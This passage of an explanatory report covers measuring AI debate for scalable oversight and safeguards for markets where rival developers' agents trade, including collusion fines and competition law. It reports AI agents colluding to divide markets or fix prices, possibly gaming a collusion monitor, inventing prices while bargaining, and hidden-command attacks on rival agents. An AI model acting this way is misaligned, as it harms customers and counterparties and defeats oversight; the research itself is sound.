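An overseer first needs questions that are too hard for the judge but have answers the overseer knows. On these, each model should defend the right answer in half of the debates and the wrong answer in the other half. Suppose model A wins 90% of its debates against model B when A defends the truth, and B wins 60% when B does. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns these rates into *t* + *s* and *t* − *s*, where *s* is now A's lead in skill:

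*t* + *s* = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20
*t* − *s* = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

This gives a truth advantage *t* of 1.3 and a skill gap *s* of 0.9. The judge is right 75% of the time on average and would be right 79% of the time if the debaters were equally skilled. A drop in *t* on a new subject would be more worrying than a rise in *s*, because having the debaters swap sides can't restore a lost truth advantage. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a similar measure, which scores an oversight method by how much better agents do when they tell the truth than when they deceive.

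The mixed pair then has to beat both two copies of A and two copies of B with the same judge. Comparing it with the average of the two same-model pairs would make it look better than it is, since an overseer could use the better of those pairs. It should also beat the judge working alone and the judge with a single written critique. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. They recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

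The overseer can test for favouritism by having another program rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style and seeing whether the verdicts change. They can also replace the judge with one from another developer. To find where a debate is likely to miss the truth, they can count the questions that both debaters get wrong when they answer alone, and how often they choose the same wrong answer.

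The overseer should also count how often each debater concedes its assigned side, and plant known errors in one debater's arguments to see whether the other objects. Repeating this test after the models have worked together for some time matters most if they were chosen for their independence, because a test at the start can't show whether that independence lasts.

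## Rules and safeguards for markets where agents from rival developers trade

A shopper or supplier usually controls only one of the agents in a deal and has no say in how another developer trained the other, whereas an overseer who sets up a debate chooses both debaters. Protection for shoppers and suppliers therefore has to come from software around their own agent, from the platform where the agents meet, or from the law.

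### What companies already use

Companies automated some of their bargaining before today's models existed. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Walmart system, dating from 2022 or earlier, that negotiated with people representing its suppliers.

Companies have published shared standards for deals with agents on both sides. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, lets agents from different developers find each other and exchange messages in a common format. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released that September, covers checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, adds "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. For example, if a user signs a mandate to buy a coat for no more than 150 dollars, the shop and the payment company can check that the purchase fits it.

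A mandate establishes whether the agent had permission to buy, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying $149 for a coat that a better negotiator would have bought for $110.

### Blocking deals that lose money

The simplest safeguard is a program that checks every offer against the principal's limit and stops the agent from accepting anything worse. In the supply-contract experiment, 19.2% of the lowest-tier models' deals lost money for one side. Such a program could have caught all of these deals because the profit formulas were known.

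Erdogan and colleagues found that even a recent model can need this check. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over a single price and each knew only its own limit, an agent tried to accept a deal at a loss in 8.9% of negotiations. The rate fell to 5.6% when the agents also knew whether a profitable price existed, and to zero when they could see both limits. A program could prevent these mistakes without revealing either agent's limit.

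The program should report a blocked deal only to its own agent. If the other side could tell an automatic block from an ordinary refusal, it could work out the limit by halving the range with each offer. Ten offers would be enough to find a limit between $0 and $1,024 to the nearest dollar.

The check also works only on formal offers, which agents bargaining in ordinary chat may not make. And it doesn't prevent lopsided deals within the limits, such as those in which o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini Flash.

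### How much agents should reveal

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether agents trade better when they know more about each other. They used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and varied only what the agents knew. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values or costs. At the middle level, it also got a rough signal about the others, such as how they ranked by value. At the highest level, it saw everyone's exact figures.

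The clearest harm from full information came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each wanting to trade one item. All six named a price at the same time and couldn't revise it. Software then matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was too low.

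For example, a buyer might value an item at 100 dollars while the seller's cost is 60. If each knows only their own figure, the buyer might bid 85 and the seller might ask for 75, so they trade at the midpoint of 80. If each can also see the other's figure, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller might ask for 95. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 40 dollars.

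With most of the models, markets captured a smaller share of the possible gains when exact figures replaced rankings. The share fell from 94.6% to 64.1% in markets of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and from 97.4% to 62.1% in markets of Grok 4.7 agents. The software still matched suitable buyers and sellers, and the matched pairs could have produced over 99% of the gains if they had all traded. With every model, sellers asked for higher markups over their costs.

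Erdogan and colleagues also ran the auctions with pairs of models from different developers. The table shows the percentage-point change in captured gains when agents saw exact figures instead of rankings. The columns show the potential gain from the last worthwhile trade in the market.

| Models | Small gain | Medium gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | −12.7 | −8.6 |
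| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2.1 | −11.3 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | −7.2 | −17.0 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2.1 | +1.0 | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −1.0 | −7.3 | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | −1.0 | −16.9 | −10.2 |

Overall, all six pairs did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

Secrecy isn't always better. When two agents swapped ten kinds of goods instead of two, all ten models found better trades with exact values than with rankings, and nine also made larger gains. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained from full information even with two goods, by 10.8 to 23.8 points, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly lost.

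When agents bargained over one price, full information could produce more deals but less even ones. With six messages allowed, it raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the evenness of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is an equal split and 0 gives one side everything. Sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

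A neutral mediator may be able to use exact figures more safely than agents negotiating directly. Erdogan and colleagues gave the figures to a mediator that proposed the trade with the largest total gain, which either agent could reject, and the results were close to the best possible. On the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact figures. However, both sides would have to trust whoever runs the mediator, because the figures would reveal the worst deal each would accept.

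These experiments didn't measure how much a model's answers vary across repeats of the same prompt, so the smaller differences between pairs are uncertain. The large losses in the auctions are harder to explain as chance.

### Which offer arrives first

A platform also decides which offers an agent sees, and in what order. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, compare their proposals and pay. The best models came close to the ideal result when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

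If customers' agents favor the first proposals they receive, a restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food. A platform could remove this incentive for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them in random order. Each customer would have to wait a short time.

### Labels and tests

Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, so a platform might have to tell them. Anthropic didn't test whether knowing the model in advance would have changed what people did. The developer's name alone wouldn't have helped, because both agents were Claude models. A useful label would give the exact model version and its results on similar purchases.

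Showing the other side the same label could be dangerous, because an agent that knows which model it faces can choose the attack most likely to work on it, such as Inject+Voss's hidden commands against GPT-4o-mini.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that the Project Swap researchers suggest going further than labels. They point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

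Such a certificate would need to cover bargaining with other developers' models. In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, full information caused a loss of 7.9 points in markets of GPT-5.1 agents and 1.6 points in markets of Claude Sonnet 5 agents. When the two models shared a market, the loss was at least 7.7 points in every column of the table above. Averaging the two self-play results would have predicted a loss of just under 5 points.

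### A written ban and a system of fines

Checking a single deal isn't enough to detect collusion, because each sale may look normal. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preventing collusion: telling agents not to collude, and fining them when the market looked collusive.

Two firms each made products A and B. Firm 1 could make A for 40 dollars and B for 50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and a product's price fell as their combined output rose. In the study by Lin and colleagues that this experiment builds on, the price was 100 minus half the total quantity.

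With that formula, competing firms each make about 47 units of the product that costs them less to produce and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63 dollars, and each firm earns 1,444 dollars per round. If each firm leaves its higher-cost product to its rival, it can make 60 units of its lower-cost product, sell them for 70 dollars each and earn 1,800 dollars. Customers then pay more and get fewer units. The firms can reach this arrangement without exchanging messages because each can see the other's past quantities.

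Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms had divided the market beyond the competitive level. Each figure in the table averages 15 runs.

| Models | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
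| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Without rules, pairs of agents from different developers averaged 3.2 and same-model pairs averaged 3.0. Using a rival developer's model therefore did not protect customers, which agrees with Lee's results for markets with four sellers.

The ban prohibited agents from coordinating quantities, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. The average score fell only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.02. Grok-4 Fast colluded less and GPT-5 Mini colluded more, but with 15 runs each, these changes might be noise.

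Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost just by telling it to avoid collusion. Their agents set prices, so a seller could comply by charging less. Here the agents had to recognise that specialising in the cheaper product, which looks like good business, was the prohibited behaviour. The firms were also told in the same notice to maximise their own profit.

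The four-step system of fines lowered the average score to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

1. A program with fixed thresholds checked the public quantities for specialisation, concentration and suspiciously similar moves.
2. A firm that crossed a threshold got a warning.
3. If the pattern continued, the firm paid 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
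4. A firm that persisted could lose access to the market for several rounds. Firms that changed course could earn their way back to good standing.

Fines deter collusion if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain. In the example above, each firm gains about 356 dollars per round by dividing the market. A fine of 35% of 1,800 dollars is 630 dollars, which is enough only if the firm expects to be caught at least 56% of the time. If the fine is 75%, a 26% chance of being caught is enough.

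The threat of fines alone did not make the agents follow the rules. In 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action against at least one firm in 81 of them. Almost a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

The results also leave doubt about how much customers gained. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, which the score also measured, and the notices advised firms to diversify. Agents could have learned to satisfy the program without competing harder, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop came from fines. Prices would be a better measure of whether customers benefited.

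### Damages, or one more seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices while testing three remedies for collusion. The experiment used the market from Fish and colleagues' study, with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4. The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from a firm's profit, which grew the longer the firm overcharged and the further prices rose above the competitive level. The last added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two firms.

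This table covers the prompt that produced the higher prices. Garra's collusion index uses prices instead of profits, so 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

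The warning had more effect in Garra's experiment than the written ban had in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets, but penalties worked better in both experiments. Garra's agents never learned that a regulator existed. They saw only that high prices earned less than expected, and their notes contain no clear sign that they guessed why.

The random seller had the largest effect. It resembles the erratic GPT-5 nano agents and Q-learning programs that kept prices from settling in other markets. The random seller also took customers, as any competitor would, so the experiment can't separate disruption from ordinary competition. Prices ended below this market's competitive level of about 1.38. A regulator can't easily add a new seller to every market, and Garra considers damages more practical. He treats the effect sizes as exploratory because he tested only one model, with seven runs per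 condition.

### When the law sees no agreement

Competition law in the US, the EU and the UK prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices. EU and UK law also covers "concerted practices", where firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. But a shop may generally watch a rival's price and decide on its own to match it.

Software doesn't change this when people have made the agreement. In 2015 and 2016, American and British authorities acted against poster sellers on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices.

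Explicit collusion between agents leaves similar evidence. When Claude Opus 5 emailed a rival a proposed minimum price and the rival accepted, the messages read like a cartel agreement. It is unclear whether they would count as an agreement between the agents' owners if neither owner knew about them. The Commission's guidelines suggest that ignorance would not excuse European firms. The article *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the same question of responsibility for ordinary deals, which could fall on the firm that deployed the agent, the AI provider, or whoever wrote the prompt.

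Tacit collusion is harder for competition law to address. Lee's sellers sent no messages, and each chose its own price. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note, legal scholars have warned for years that algorithms blur the line between firms that agree and firms that merely behave alike.

Recent American action has focused on software that competitors share. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over a program that used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use in common. Two shops that use different developers' models and see only public prices don't obviously share anything, yet in *Institutional AI* mixed pairs divided markets as much as same-model pairs did.

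Authorities could instead look at results and charge firms for the harm, as with Garra's damages. This would also help because the seller that leads a price increase may profit least from it. In Lee's markets where DeepSeek slightly undercut Gemini and sold more, damages equal to the overcharge times the number of sales would cost each DeepSeek seller about 12% more than each Gemini seller. But a penalty for leading the price increase would fall only on Gemini's owner.

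Under a rule based on results, authorities could mistake a firm with rising costs for a colluder, because they rarely know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price only because they wrote the demand formula.

### Who decides how hard an agent may bargain

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers push for a client while respecting a reasonable outcome. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The Chinese news article *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" between models and declined to comment.

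Rules for lawyers could help separate bluffing from fraud. American professional standards prohibit lawyers from lying to the other side about material facts, but generally don't count statements about the price a client would accept as material facts. By that standard, an agent could falsely claim that it can't go above 1,000 dollars, but Opus 5.5's invented prices from a previous distributor would probably be forbidden.

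If developers set such rules, they can train them into every copy of a model. But a developer can't bind its rivals, and its customers may leave if honest agents get worse deals. Project Swap suggests that agents might lose little by cooperating. Half of its 201 agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also tried to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus added six times as much. But all the agents were Claude models, and some of the cooperative ones accepted a less-preferred book so that everyone would have one, a concession that another developer's agent might not return.

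Another view is that the principal should decide, as clients do with lawyers. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would make it clearer who authorised what, but it wouldn't protect the other party, who hasn't signed the document.

A platform can apply the same rules to every developer's agents and remove those that break them, but it may also have its own interests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. A platform that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to stop this unless the law requires it.

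*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agent markets deliberately before they emerge on their own, with some control over how far trouble inside them can spread to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and several of the same co-authors, calls for permanent digital identities, records that nobody can alter and contracts that software can verify. A permanent identity would stop an agent that cheated its partners from returning under a new name.

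Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency, so that richer people couldn't outbid everyone else for shared resources. But equal budgets wouldn't make the agents equally skilled. At the price gap in Project Deal, 100 dollars would buy about 13% more with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT prompt competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could help people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, but that inequality could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most money.
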